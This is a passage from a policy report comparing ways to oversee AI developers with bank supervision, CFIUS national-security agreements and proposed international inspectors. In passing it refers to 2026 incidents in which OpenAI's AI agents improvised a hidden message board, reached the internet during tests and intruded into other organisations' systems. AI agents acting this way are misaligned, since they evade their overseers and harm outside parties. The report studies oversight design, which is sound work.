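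Such an arrangement would keep the evaluators' skills, but it's less clear that lab staff would still trust them. Engineers who have worked with METR for years would still know it if a public agency hired it, but they might talk less freely if a remark over lunch could lead an official to stop their training run. Neither company's 2026 program tests this, because no government chose the evaluators.

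### Training officials and borrowing engineers

Governments can also build up their own knowledge. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a national registry of the most advanced models. Developers would confidentially disclose how much computing and data they used, which tests they ran, and what they know about a model's abilities and risks, but they would not have to meet any standard. The registry's staff would see every developer's disclosures, while a resident sees only one company. Hadfield hopes any later regulator would grow out of the registry. Staff who only read disclosures would not learn to run tests, so they would need models to practice on.

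Borrowing engineers from the developers is the quickest way to get both testing skill and knowledge of a particular company. Stein and colleagues suggest that officials and appointed experts might team up with senior lab staff for the most complex tests. This creates a conflict of interest, which a second California law, AB 1405, partly addresses. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not assign anyone to an audit who, within the previous 12 months, was materially responsible for its subject at the same company.

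With a median lead of seven weeks, the top model would change about seven times during the engineer's one-year wait, so much of what the engineer knew about particular models would be out of date. Knowledge of how the company makes decisions should last longer. An agency could send an Anthropic engineer to OpenAI without the wait, but OpenAI would worry about its trade secrets, as both companies did when they negotiated with evaluators.

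### What a desk can teach

Residence is most useful for learning one company's systems. OpenAI researchers told METR that the company's models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. A resident who had heard this over the summer could have asked for a search of the shared folder on the first day, instead of after two visits. The resident would also have known whom to ask about the meaning of "PHASEONE".

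Most of the improvement between visits came from better data, however, and a remote team with a legal right to the same data would have gained a lot too. The investigators also learned about OpenAI's systems by interviewing people about a specific problem. A resident with no problem to investigate might learn more slowly, and might mostly learn what staff choose to mention.

Residence helps much less with the other two shortages. Watching researchers work is a poor substitute for running tests. Residence also doesn't add people to read records, although someone who knows where the important ones are can save others from reading the rest. The "zz" search replaced a collection that held less than a third of the activity with one that held over 90%, and it took no special skill once somebody knew what to look for.

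This kind of knowledge goes out of date, and it is lost when the person who has it leaves. OpenAI rebuilt much of its research security between July and November, so a resident who learned the old arrangements in June would have had to learn the new ones. An agency could post at least two people to each developer and stagger their terms, so that each newcomer overlaps with someone who already knows the developer. It could also send each resident back to the traveling testers for a few weeks a year to keep their testing skills current.

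## How large banks are supervised from inside

Bank supervisors have spent decades dealing with knowledge that builds up inside one company and leaves with the person who has it. Banks are also the closest long-running parallel to AI developers, because their risks come more from models, data and decisions than from machinery. Wills and Bennett both build on this precedent, which includes two failures that official investigators have studied closely. In one, examiners had desks at the bank, and in the other, supervisors had already told the bank about many of its weaknesses.

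### A year with one bank

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervised such firms, mostly in 2014. The researchers worked there and aimed to explain the job without judging how well it protects anyone. In early 2016 the New York Fed oversaw twelve of the sixteen financial firms that the Federal Reserve (the Fed) supervised most intensively.

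Each of those firms had its own team of eight to 21 people, with an average of 12. An average of nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans or a shortage of cash, also worked on each firm. At that rate, five AI developers would need about 105 officials.

A senior officer leads the team and deals with the bank's chief executive and board. Financial analysts follow the bank's earnings and capital. Other members cover internal matters such as pay incentives and the bank's response to earlier criticism. Since a reorganization in 2011, the team has also included specialists who study how each main business makes money. The Fed had concluded from the 2008 financial crisis that supervisors needed to understand a bank's strategy as well as its risk controls. A supervisory team at an AI developer that spoke only to safety staff would similarly miss the developer's strategy, since research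 leads decide what to train and why.

The team starts each year with a plan that it does not show to the bank. The senior officer lists the bank's main risks and decides which to study in depth. About half of the team's work concerns that bank alone, and the rest goes to projects that cover several firms, such as the annual review of whether each one holds enough capital.

Routine monitoring and other everyday work took up about 60% of staff time in 2014. The team can request any report the bank produces and can log in to the bank's internal reporting systems. It receives some reports daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. Supervisors pay particular attention to reports for senior managers and the board, because these show what the decision makers knew. There are too many reports to read closely, so supervisors mainly look for changes.

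Resident examiners also meet managers regularly, sometimes without an agenda, and ask questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" They often ask several people the same question, since inconsistent answers can signal trouble. At OpenAI, this practice might have revealed before the July attack that only one team knew about the agents' message board.

When something worries the team, it can ask for extra data and test a few transactions, or it can open a formal examination. An examination starts with a letter to the bank and a memo listing the questions, and ends with a closing meeting and a written report. The informal route can lead to the same penalties, and teams often prefer it because it is quicker.

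Once a year the team proposes ratings from 1 (best) to 5 for the bank's risk management, financial condition and overall state. Officials normally review the ratings of all the largest firms together, to keep them consistent, before a central committee approves them. A poor rating can stop a bank from merging or opening branches.

### What happens to a finding

Supervisors can respond to a problem in several ways. The table gives the number of each response that the New York Fed's largest firms received between January 2011 and November 2014, rounded to the nearest ten.

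| Response | What it does | Public? | Number | Average time to close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention (MRA) | Requires the bank to fix a problem within a reasonable time | No | 1,340 | 1.4 years |
| Matter requiring immediate attention | Requires the bank to start at once | No | 160 | 1.0 years |
| Memorandum of understanding or similar agreement | Commits the bank to fix several problems, often under restrictions | No | 20 | Those still open averaged 2.3 years |
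| Formal action, such as an order or a fine | Has legal force, and a breach can bring fines or limits on growth | Usually | 20 | 0.5 years |

Confidential notices of the first two kinds made up 97% of the total, and the Fed can issue them without the bank's consent. If a bank doesn't fix the problem, supervisors can escalate to a more severe response, though they can also start with a severe one.

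Resolved MRAs had been open for 1.4 years on average, and the 660 still open averaged 1.7 years. The most capable AI model keeps its lead for a median of about seven weeks, so roughly ten models could hold that position in turn over 1.4 years. A supervisor of AI companies who used MRAs would need much shorter deadlines, or would have to direct the MRAs at a company's procedures, since any given model would soon be out of date.

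Confidentiality makes sense for banks because depositors who learned of a poor rating might withdraw their money and cause the failure that supervisors were trying to prevent. An AI developer's customers can't cause it to fail that way. The remaining reasons for secrecy are to protect trade secrets and to avoid telling attackers about a weakness, and both are weaker once the developer has fixed the problem. A regulator could therefore publish many AI findings after a delay, which would let outsiders judge the supervisors as well as the company.

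### Why New York's examiners left the banks

Until the mid-2010s, the New York Fed's teams had offices inside the banks they supervised. For about ten years, team members spent roughly 90% of their hours on site. By 2014 this had fallen to about 55%, and the Fed was permanently moving the teams to its own offices.

Eisenbach and colleagues give two kinds of reasons for moving supervisors out of the banks. Supervisors had worked there to be near senior managers and internal systems, but better technology now let them read the systems from elsewhere. The Fed also wanted its staff to talk more to colleagues who followed other banks, and to think more independently of the bank they followed. A resident at OpenAI would similarly hear a lot about OpenAI and little about how Anthropic handles the same problems.

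The OCC has kept more of its staff at the banks. It must still fully examine every bank, even a small community bank, on site in each supervisory cycle, though since January 2026 its examiners have had much more freedom to decide what a community bank's examination covers, according to an OCC (2025) bulletin.

British regulators mostly work from their own offices and visit banks for particular reviews. When they need more expertise inside a bank, they can order the bank to pay for a "skilled person," an outside expert who investigates a specific problem and reports to the regulator. The regulator can choose the expert itself, and an AI agency with the same power could appoint groups like METR.

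Concern about data security has recently given US supervisors a new reason to go back to the banks. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reported in July that the Fed, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, plan to copy and store less of the banks' most sensitive information, use alternatives such as on-site review, and tell banks within 72 hours if their data is compromised. Supervisors once went to the bank because they could not see its systems from anywhere else, but now they may go so that the data can stay there. Bennett makes the same exception for a model's weights.

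### Checking the bank's models

Banks use models to price loans, predict defaults and estimate trading losses. In 2011 the Fed and the OCC issued guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. The two agencies and the FDIC replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026, and withdrew several related documents. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists them. The new version is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets.

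The method in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) has several parts:

1. The bank keeps an inventory of the models it is developing or using, with enough detail to understand the risks of each and of all of them together. Several models may fail at once if they rely on the same data.
2. It decides how important each model is, based on how much money depends on it and what it is for.
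3. It validates the model, normally before first use. Validators check the design and assumptions, and compare the model's predictions with what happened.
4. It keeps monitoring the model, because markets and customers change.

Throughout the process, the bank should have what the agencies call "effective challenge," meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake in it, and have enough standing to get it changed. Internal auditors then check whether the process works.

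AI developers could adopt much of this. An inventory of checkpoints might have helped OpenAI find a stray copy earlier than it did in July 2026. The requirement for standing is also useful, because a safety researcher can be expert and independent and still have no way to stop a training run.

Comparing predictions with results is harder to transfer to AI labs. If a bank's model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default within a year, the bank can count the defaults a year later. AI developers have no similar way to check a forecast of how often a model will deceive its users, because some of the deception may go unnoticed.

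The agencies also left generative AI and AI agents out of the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving," so a bank has to work out its own controls for them. The accounting firm KPMG says the agencies plan to ask the public for information about AI models, including these types. The bank supervisors Wills and Bennett hold up as an example have not yet decided how a bank should check the kind of model that OpenAI and Anthropic make.

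The guidance is not binding. Examiners won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, but they can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

### JPMorgan's faulty risk model

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, made the trades in London. The OCC had about 65 examiners on site at the bank at the time.

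The bank limited the traders' risk partly by capping value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but the worst few days. In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit. The bank then switched to a new model that cut the estimate by about half. This brought the office back within its limit without selling anything, and the traders kept adding to their positions.

JPMorgan's own investigation later found that employees were running the new model through spreadsheets and copying data between them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved the result and made the market look calmer than it was.

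The 2011 guidance was already in force, and the bank's reviewers had approved the model. Supervisors who checked only that a review had taken place would have found no problem. To find the error, somebody had to open the spreadsheet or ask why the estimated risk had halved when the portfolio had not shrunk.

A Senate subcommittee that investigated the losses reported in 2013 that JPMorgan had left data on this portfolio out of its routine reports to the OCC and had answered the OCC's questions with general assurances. The bank was therefore partly responsible for the examiners' incomplete view of the problem. But its risk reports showed that the office had repeatedly exceeded its limits, and the OCC did not investigate.

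Supervisors had also missed earlier chances. In 2010 the OCC told the same office to document its investment decisions better but did not make sure that it did. The Fed's inspector general found in 2014 that the New York Fed had planned examinations of the office in 2008 and 2010 but conducted neither.

The case is strong evidence against relying only on examiners stationed in a bank. The examiners worked in the bank's offices but depended on reports the bank compiled, and the most important activity took place in another country. Access to the trading data would have helped them more than being on site, as long as someone followed up on the broken limits.

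### Silicon Valley Bank's long list of problems

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had more of the relevant information. The bank had put much of its money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022, and the unrecorded losses grew larger than its capital. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that 94% of its deposits were uninsured and that most came from venture-backed technology companies. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss from selling securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more. Regulators closed it on March 10.

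Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Fed's own review that year, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

Part of a second review, by the consulting firm Starling, came out in September 2026. Starling concluded that supervisors "knew or should have known" about Silicon Valley Bank's serious weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the collapse, but did not make the bank deal with them promptly. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reports that the review blamed a culture in which staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain they were right. Staff were also unclear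 about who could make decisions.

The Fed has not released the full Starling report. The first findings mainly assess the conclusions of three earlier government reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026). Barr had partly blamed a 2018 loosening of bank rules and the Fed's supervision afterwards. Starling rejected that explanation, and Senator Elizabeth Warren accused its review of trying to "rewrite history." She had earlier asked for an investigation into Starling's hiring because of the firm's connections to Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor. But Barr's and Starling's reviews both found that supervisors were too slow to make the bank fix its problems.

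"Knew or should have known" covers two different mistakes, failing to see a problem and failing to act on it, and Barr's review found some of each. Supervisors did not grasp how serious the weaknesses were as the bank grew, and better data or a closer view might have helped them. They also moved slowly on the weaknesses they had identified, and a desk at the bank would have made no difference to that.

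OpenAI made both mistakes in 2026. Its leaders had not heard of the message board, and its on-call staff let the June 27 alert pass. An outside official would also have been reluctant to act without certainty, probably more so, because experts disagree much more about what an AI agent's odd behavior means than about a bond's market price. OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for severe alerts lets its staff pause a run without being certain. An AI agency could adopt a similar rule for its officials.

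Michelle Bowman, the Fed's current vice chair for supervision, has introduced monthly reports in which examiners can take unresolved concerns directly to senior officials. Such reports would have given Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors about a dozen chances to do so between March 2022 and the bank's collapse. A monthly schedule would be too slow at an AI developer, since only two weeks passed between the June 27 alert and the attack on Hugging Face.

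### A higher bar for findings

In the April *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) told Fed examiners to concentrate on material financial risks. Examiners may now issue a matter requiring attention (MRA) over a threat to a bank's soundness only if the problem has already done significant harm to the bank's finances or creates "a significant probability of significant harm." They need evidence that their estimate is plausible. For lesser problems they can make an observation, which the bank is free to ignore. They will also normally make only an observation if a bank finds a serious problem itself and promptly starts fixing it.

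If a bank's internal auditors are competent, examiners must also rely on them to confirm that the bank has fixed a problem. Examiners may no longer keep a finding open to see whether the fix lasts, though they can issue a new one if it doesn't. They need special approval for reviews that compare several of the largest banks.

The OCC and the FDIC adopted similar standards in a rule finalized on August 27. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* notes that the rule's definition of harm covers every part of the agencies' standard bank rating except the quality of management. Bloomberg Government's *Fed Says Bank Supervisors Should Focus on Material Risk in Exams* (2025) cites an earlier Bloomberg News report that Bowman planned to cut the Fed's supervision staff by roughly 30%.

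The regulators have a reasonable case that a bank with many supervisory findings may struggle to tell which ones matter. The New York Fed issued 1,340 matters requiring attention (MRAs) to twelve firms in under four years, an average of more than 100 each. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open findings but didn't fix the weaknesses that led to its failure.

Critics quoted in *How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision*, a Reuters article published by the Miami Herald, reply that lapses in controls or governance may pose no immediate danger but lead to trouble later. JPMorgan's history supports them. In 2010 the OCC found that the bank had documented decisions poorly, the kind of procedural weakness that examiners would now probably put in an observation.

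The new standards would work badly for AI oversight. Before July 2026, the signs of trouble at OpenAI were procedural, such as tests run without monitors and staff who didn't understand what the agents' messages meant. On June 27, an official could not have shown the required significant probability of significant financial harm. Even a standard that counted harm to other companies would have been hard to meet.

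Guynn and Williams want examiners to measure banks against the Fed's own expectations, not against the best bank in the group. That limit on comparing firms would also hamper a new AI agency, which would have few expectations to start from. Comparing how five developers monitor their agents would be one of the quickest ways to develop some expectations.

Bank supervisors are more lenient about problems that a bank reports itself, and this could be worth copying for AI developers. OpenAI took 29 days after documenting the Medicare intrusion to tell Australia about it. A developer would have more reason to report quickly if it knew that doing so would spare it a formal finding. The leniency should probably not cover intrusions into other organizations' systems, because the victims need to know regardless of what the developer prefers.

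### What banks have that AI developers lack

Bank supervisors use agreed measures of danger. Capital, liquidity and losses are measured in dollars, and the rules define when a bank is "well capitalized." This lets Guynn and Williams give examiners a clear test, under which a loss that would push a bank below that level always counts as significant harm. Measures can be wrong, as JPMorgan's value at risk was, but the bank could find the error by recalculating the figure. Nobody has an equivalent threshold for an AI model's tendency to deceive, so an official and a developer could disagree about whether the same test result shows a problem.

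Banks also depend on the government every day. A bank needs a charter to operate and deposit insurance to attract ordinary customers, and in an emergency it can borrow from the Fed. Supervisors can get a lot done with a private letter because the bank knows what they could withdraw. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank within two days of its announcement. AI developers don't need a federal license to train or sell a model, so a similar letter to one of them would have much less force. Wills proposes a power to revoke licenses, which would change this. If Congress gave officials access to a developer without such a power, they could end up where the OCC was in 2010, with a sound finding that the company didn't act on.

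Finally, the Fed has trained staff and written procedures. At the end of 2014 the New York Fed had about 675 people in its supervision group, including about forty newly hired examiners and specialists in training programs. The equivalent of 27 full-time staff worked on model risk alone. Supervisors had manuals, standard reporting forms and colleagues who had done the same job at another bank. The head of a supervisory team stayed for an average of 2.3 years, well under the five-year limit that the Fed sets to keep supervisors independent. Such short terms work when one bank's accounts look much like another's and a trained successor is available. An AI agency would have fewer companies to move people between and, for several years, nobody with experience of the job.

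## National-security agreements that place monitors inside telecom and software firms

Most American companies don't need the equivalent of a bank charter, but some need government approval when a foreign investor wants to buy in or a foreign-owned company wants a license to carry communications. Officials can use the approval process to get the company to sign a mitigation agreement, a binding contract that says who may access its data or code and who will check compliance. Agencies then monitor the company mainly through written reports, occasional visits, and people the company employs or pays.

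### How a review ends in an agreement

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) brings together nine federal departments and offices, with the Treasury in the chair. It examines foreign takeovers of US businesses, certain smaller investments and some purchases of land, and asks whether they threaten national security. Companies usually file voluntarily, because the government normally leaves a cleared deal alone afterwards. CFIUS can also open a case on a deal that nobody reported, even after completion. A full case goes as follows:

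1. Officials review the deal for up to 45 days and can then investigate for up to 45 more.
2. If they find a risk that no other law deals with, they can propose terms. The terms must resolve the risk, and CFIUS must be able to verify and monitor compliance with them.
3. The companies accept the terms, withdraw and refile to get more time, or give up the deal.
4. If no terms would be enough, CFIUS can send the case to the President, who has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal.

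Companies filed 207 full notices with CFIUS in 2025, according to its annual report for that year. CFIUS investigated 114 and cleared 15 with an agreement, about 7% of all notices. Companies withdrew 61, in most cases after CFIUS told them the deal posed a risk, and refiled 51. In seven cases they abandoned the deal because CFIUS could find no adequate terms or they rejected the terms it proposed. The President blocked two deals. The Justice Department has argued that far fewer deals would clear without monitoring, so companies have their own reasons to accept it.

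The Committee for the Assessment of Foreign Participation in the United States Telecommunications Services Sector, usually called Team Telecom, reviews foreign-owned phone and satellite companies. The Attorney General chairs it, and the other members are the Defense and Homeland Security departments. It advises the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which issues the licenses. According to the Justice Department's *Team Telecom* page, it can recommend granting a license, granting it with conditions, or refusing or revoking it. It can also reopen the case of a company that already has a license. A 2020 executive order, summarized on a Justice Department page about the committee, gives it 120 days to review most applications and 210 at most.

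When Team Telecom recommends conditions, the FCC writes the company's promises into the license, which makes them enforceable under communications law, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Team Telecom can't punish a breach itself. It has to persuade the FCC that the company broke its promises, as Morgan Lewis' *First of Its Kind Enforcement Action Portends FCC's Expanded National Security Role* (2026) notes. In January 2026, after agencies had worked together as Team Telecom for more than two decades, the FCC settled with the satellite operator Marlink, which had given foreign employees access without notifying the Justice Department. Marlink paid $175,000 and agreed to a compliance plan, according to Reed Smith, another law firm.

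### What an agreement puts inside a software firm

CFIUS negotiates each agreement separately, but most draw on the same parts. The table lists those that matter most for a software company and what each is likely to miss.

| Part | What it does in a software firm | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security officer | An employee whom officials have approved runs daily compliance and reports violations | Problems that colleagues keep quiet about |
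| Security director | A board member checks that major decisions fit the agreement | Decisions that never reach the board |
| Access limits | Only authorized people can open certain data, code or systems, often on a separate network | Misuse by someone with valid access |
| Access logs | Records show who opened what, and when | Copies outside the logged systems |
| Source-code review | Outside engineers read the code that the company runs or ships | Harm that looks like ordinary code |
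| Outside monitor | A contractor follows compliance all year and reports to officials | Whatever the company doesn't show it |
| Outside auditor | A contractor checks compliance over a set period | Problems that leave no trace in the records |
| Government site visit | Officials interview staff, inspect records and test the access controls | Most of what happens between visits |
| Penalty | The company pays for a breach | The harm, which has already happened |

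*Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024), by GAO, the agency that audits the federal government for Congress, examined 19 national-security agreements. The sample was too small to represent all such agreements, but it suggests how common each provision may be. Seventeen required the company to hire people who met set criteria, 16 gave officials a right to enter and inspect, 11 required particular policies or procedures, and eight required an outside auditor or monitor.

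The security officer is the role in these agreements that most resembles a resident regulator, because the officer works at the company every day and knows its staff and systems. One agreement that GAO read gave the company 14 days to nominate a US citizen with no other nationality who could qualify for a Secret-level clearance. Officials interview the candidates and can reject them.

CFIUS expects security officers and security directors to act in what they reasonably believe is the national security interest, to meet officials without anyone else from the company present, and to report any conflict with their other duties. The 2026 evaluation programs place no similar duties on an AI developer's employees.

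A company can still undermine the people placed inside it under these agreements. In one case, a firm's majority shareholders had all its independent directors removed, which left the security director's post vacant and the board's security committee defunct. CFIUS resolved the case in 2024 with an $8.5 million penalty, which also covered a possible transfer of intellectual property to outsiders.

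Some agreements also contain a version of a hold point. A company may have to notify the government before moving its data to another location, and wait until officials confirm that they don't object. For an AI developer, a similar clause could cover moving a model's weights to a new data center. Compliance would be easy to check, because the data center operator would have its own record of the move.

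### Who pays the monitor

In one agreement that GAO read, the company had to replace some of its software, and an outside monitor visited to review the work and reported periodically to officials. The Justice Department has asked for monitors in specialized fields such as accounting and technology, according to *Department of Justice Announces Increased Monitoring and Enforcement of National Security Agreements*, a 2020 alert from the law firm Wiley.

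The company hires and pays the monitor, so the government gets technical help without paying for it. But a monitor who wants to keep the contract, or win the next one, may be lenient. Officials can reject a nominee and comment on the monitoring plan, and some agreements require monitors to avoid or disclose conflicts of interest. However, the company draws up the list of nominees, and a competent but lenient monitor could pass every check.

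A company under a mitigation agreement pays its monitor but can't shut the monitor out without breaching a contract with the government. METR has the reverse problem, because AI developers don't pay it but can refuse it access. Officials could reduce the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its monitor by choosing the monitor themselves and charging the company a levy. They could do the same for AI evaluators.

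### How often officials look

At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and its agencies had made 40 site visits that year. In 2024 they made 79 visits and ended the year with 242 agreements, according to the law firm Pillsbury's summary, *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. At the 2025 rate, the average agreement would get a visit about every six years, and at the 2024 rate about every three. Visits are not spread evenly, since officials give priority to complicated agreements, serious risks and companies with a poor record, GAO found. Officials can also conduct visits by video.

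Government shutdowns probably explain some of the drop, as CFIUS reported considerable staff shortages in 2025, but policy may explain more. MLex (2026) recounts that Treasury official Paul Rosen told companies during the Biden administration to expect more site visits, and said in November 2024 that the department had nearly doubled its monitoring team over several years. In its February 2025 investment policy, the Trump administration instead preferred agreements that "consist of concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time," as quoted in A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. CFIUS ended 23 agreements in 2025.

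The Defense Department aims to have each case officer monitor about 15 mitigation agreements. An officer who works 1,700 hours a year can spend a little over two hours a week on each. The New York Fed, by comparison, had about 21 people for each of its largest firms. Mitigation agreements can work with so little official time only because the company's own staff and contractors do most of the checking.

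Nobody publishes a comparable count for Team Telecom. The Wiley alert says only that the Justice Department was monitoring over 135% more agreements in 2020 than a decade earlier, a figure that includes its CFIUS cases.

### TikTok's plan with Oracle

The most ambitious attempt to oversee a software company through a national-security agreement concerned TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. ByteDance bought an American app, Musical.ly, in 2017 and merged it into TikTok. CFIUS later reviewed the purchase, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its US business. ByteDance instead entered negotiations over an agreement, and a redacted draft dated August 23, 2022, is in the court record filed with the U.S. Supreme Court (2024).

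TikTok started carrying out much of the plan without waiting for a signature, under the name Project Texas, and said it had spent more than $2 billion on it. The plan had four main elements:

- A separate unit, TikTok U.S. Data Security, would employ the people who handled American users' data. Its board would consist of directors the government had approved.
- Oracle, the American software and cloud company, would store the data and control the gateways through which any of it could leave.
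- Oracle would also inspect the app's source code and compile it, meaning that it would turn the code into the program people install. Users would then get a program built from the code Oracle had received, which would stop ByteDance from showing inspectors one version and shipping another.
- Other outside firms would audit the arrangement, and the government could suspend the app in the United States if TikTok broke certain promises.

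The plan for TikTok would have made the movement of data and code depend on a cloud company's systems. That company would also have done most of the daily monitoring, so no official would have needed to work on site. The plan was far more intrusive than either of the 2026 programs at AI developers, whose evaluators can read some systems but cannot control any.

Officials rejected TikTok's proposed agreement. The Justice Department (2024) argued in court that it was inadequate, and much of its case concerned things nobody could check. The government's lawyer told the appeals court that TikTok's code ran to two billion lines and changed about 1,000 times a day. By the government's account, Oracle would have needed three years to review it all, and at that rate of change TikTok's engineers would have made more than a million further changes by then. CBS News quoted TikTok's own petition as describing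 "millions of lines" of code, written by thousands of engineers over several years.

Oracle could have concentrated on the code that handles personal data and, after a first pass, looked only at changes. This would have worked reasonably well for the worry that TikTok might send Americans' data to China, because data has to leave through some gateway. It would have done much less for the other worry, covert manipulation of what Americans see. A recommendation system learns from users' behavior which videos to promote, so its source code doesn't fully determine what it does. An engineer who adjusted it to bury a political topic could describe the change as routine tuning.

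In the 2024 opinion upholding the law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the US market, Judge Ginsburg recounts officials' other reasons for rejecting the draft agreement (Ginsburg and Srinivasan, 2024). They believed that some American data would still go to China and that ByteDance would keep influence over the US business. They also did not trust the companies to comply in good faith, or think the government had the resources to catch violations.

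Outsiders can't judge how strong this evidence was because, Lawfare reported, much of it was classified and withheld from both the public filings and TikTok's lawyers. The court did not test the plan for itself. The legal blog Notice & Comment explains that Ginsburg declined to override officials who had held "dozens of meetings" and considered "scores of drafts." His ruling therefore shows that the government had seriously considered the agreement, but not that the agreement would have failed.

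The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing it while he sought a deal. In January 2026, TikTok announced that a new joint venture had taken over its US data, app security and content moderation. Oracle, Silver Lake (an American investment firm) and MGX (an Abu Dhabi investment company) each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps just under 20%. Oracle stores the data and checks security, and the venture said it would retrain the recommendation system on American users' data.

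The technical half of Project Texas therefore survived under different owners, which fits the officials' view that they could not make the plan work with a company they distrusted. New ownership does not shorten the code, so if Oracle would have struggled to find a hidden change in 2022, it would struggle now. The new arrangement relies on fewer people having a reason to make one.

### T-Mobile's $60 million penalty

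T-Mobile US, the phone company controlled by Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed its agreement in 2018 so that it could merge with Sprint. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021, T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorized access to certain sensitive data and did not report some of the incidents promptly, which delayed the committee's investigation. It concluded that the violations had harmed national security. T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger, which it said had affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests. The company said the data had never left the law enforcement community and that it had reported the problem in good time.

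CFIUS issued T-Mobile a notice of penalty in 2023 and settled for $60 million in 2024, about three years after the violations ended. The fine is the largest on CFIUS's public list, but it equaled less than seven hours of T-Mobile's revenue, which was about $80 billion a year.

Part of the delay may come from how CFIUS decides. All its members must agree to a penalty, and officials told GAO that having no written process for reaching agreement took up staff time and delayed enforcement. The officials could not say how many violations there had been across all agreements, because agencies kept records differently and one company report might turn out to contain several violations or none.

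CFIUS has stronger remedies than fines. It can reopen the original deal, ask a court for an order or require a remediation plan. In another 2024 case, a foreign buyer that failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary agreed to give up its stake in that subsidiary and pay up to $18 million. For minor first offenses, CFIUS may send only a letter, which counts against the company if it breaks the rules again. CFIUS disclosed no fines for 2025, though Pillsbury cautions that this doesn't prove there were none.

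The maximum fine depends on the deal. Until late 2024, it was $250,000 per violation or the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and the Sprint merger was worth billions. The basic figure is now $5 million, according to White & Case's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report key takeaways*. If an AI law copied that figure, the 80 episodes in California's complaint against OpenAI could bring fines of up to $400 million, compared with $200,000 under the state law Bonta is using.

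### What would carry over to an AI lab

Under a mitigation agreement, staff can decide whether to report an incident by checking whether it broke a term, without judging how dangerous it was. If OpenAI had promised the government that its cyber tests would have no route to the internet and that it would report any breach within a day, the staff who noticed agents on the internet in late May would only have had to confirm that it had happened. Agreements can also require training for everyone they affect, so the team that saw the message board might have known that it was reportable. A company may still report late, as T-Mobile did.

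Because terms must be verifiable, agreements would exclude some promises. An official can check whether a network is separate, whether the developer ran an agreed test on each checkpoint, or whether only forty named people opened the weights. Nobody can check a promise that a model won't deceive its users, so agreements would cover a lab's precautions much better than its models' behavior.

Source-code review has the same limit. Reviewers could read the code that scores a model's attempts in reinforcement learning and might notice that it rewards cheating, but they could not read the model's weights this way. Code review already had this gap with TikTok's recommendation system, which also learned from data. Oracle's job of compiling the TikTok app does have a useful counterpart, since an overseer could compare hashes to confirm that the deployed model is the one that was tested.

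These agreements are best suited to preventing the theft of model weights. CFIUS worries about insiders with valid access, foreign governments that might pressure them, and data leaving the country, and a lab's security staff have much the same concerns. A cloud company could hold the weights and control what leaves its systems, as Oracle was to do with TikTok's data. The company would need to be chosen carefully. Oracle, for example, would be a poor inspector of OpenAI because it is a partner in OpenAI's Stargate data centers.

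The main obstacle to using these agreements at AI labs is that CFIUS needs a foreign deal to review. Anthropic and OpenAI can raise money from American investors, or from foreign ones who take no part in running the company, without giving CFIUS much to review. When it does have a case, it can address only the risks that arise from that transaction. A foreign fund's investment in a lab might justify limits on who sees the weights, but it would hardly justify tests of whether the lab's agents break into other companies. Team Telecom has no leverage over a developer that doesn't need a communications license.

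Congress could create the missing leverage by requiring labs to sign an agreement before training above a certain amount of compute, which is close to what Wills proposes. It would also have to decide how long the duties last. CFIUS agreements generally have no end date, but current policy favors commitments that a company can complete. A lab that trains a new model every few weeks would never complete them.

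## Inspectors from other governments inside AI labs

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, August 2026) proposes that the United States and China each place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies to check that both countries are keeping to an agreed slowdown. Choussat and Khoja, who work at the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, call this whole-lab inspection. It would deliberately let a foreign government into American labs, whereas mitigation agreements are meant to keep foreign governments away from American data and code.

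About a week earlier, more than a thousand employees of top AI companies had asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Skeptics of a slowdown reply that Washington could not tell whether China was slowing down too. Tools that check what chips are doing without exposing trade secrets aren't yet robust against a hostile government. Choussat and Khoja argue that human inspectors could do this checking now.

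### What the inspectors would see and enforce

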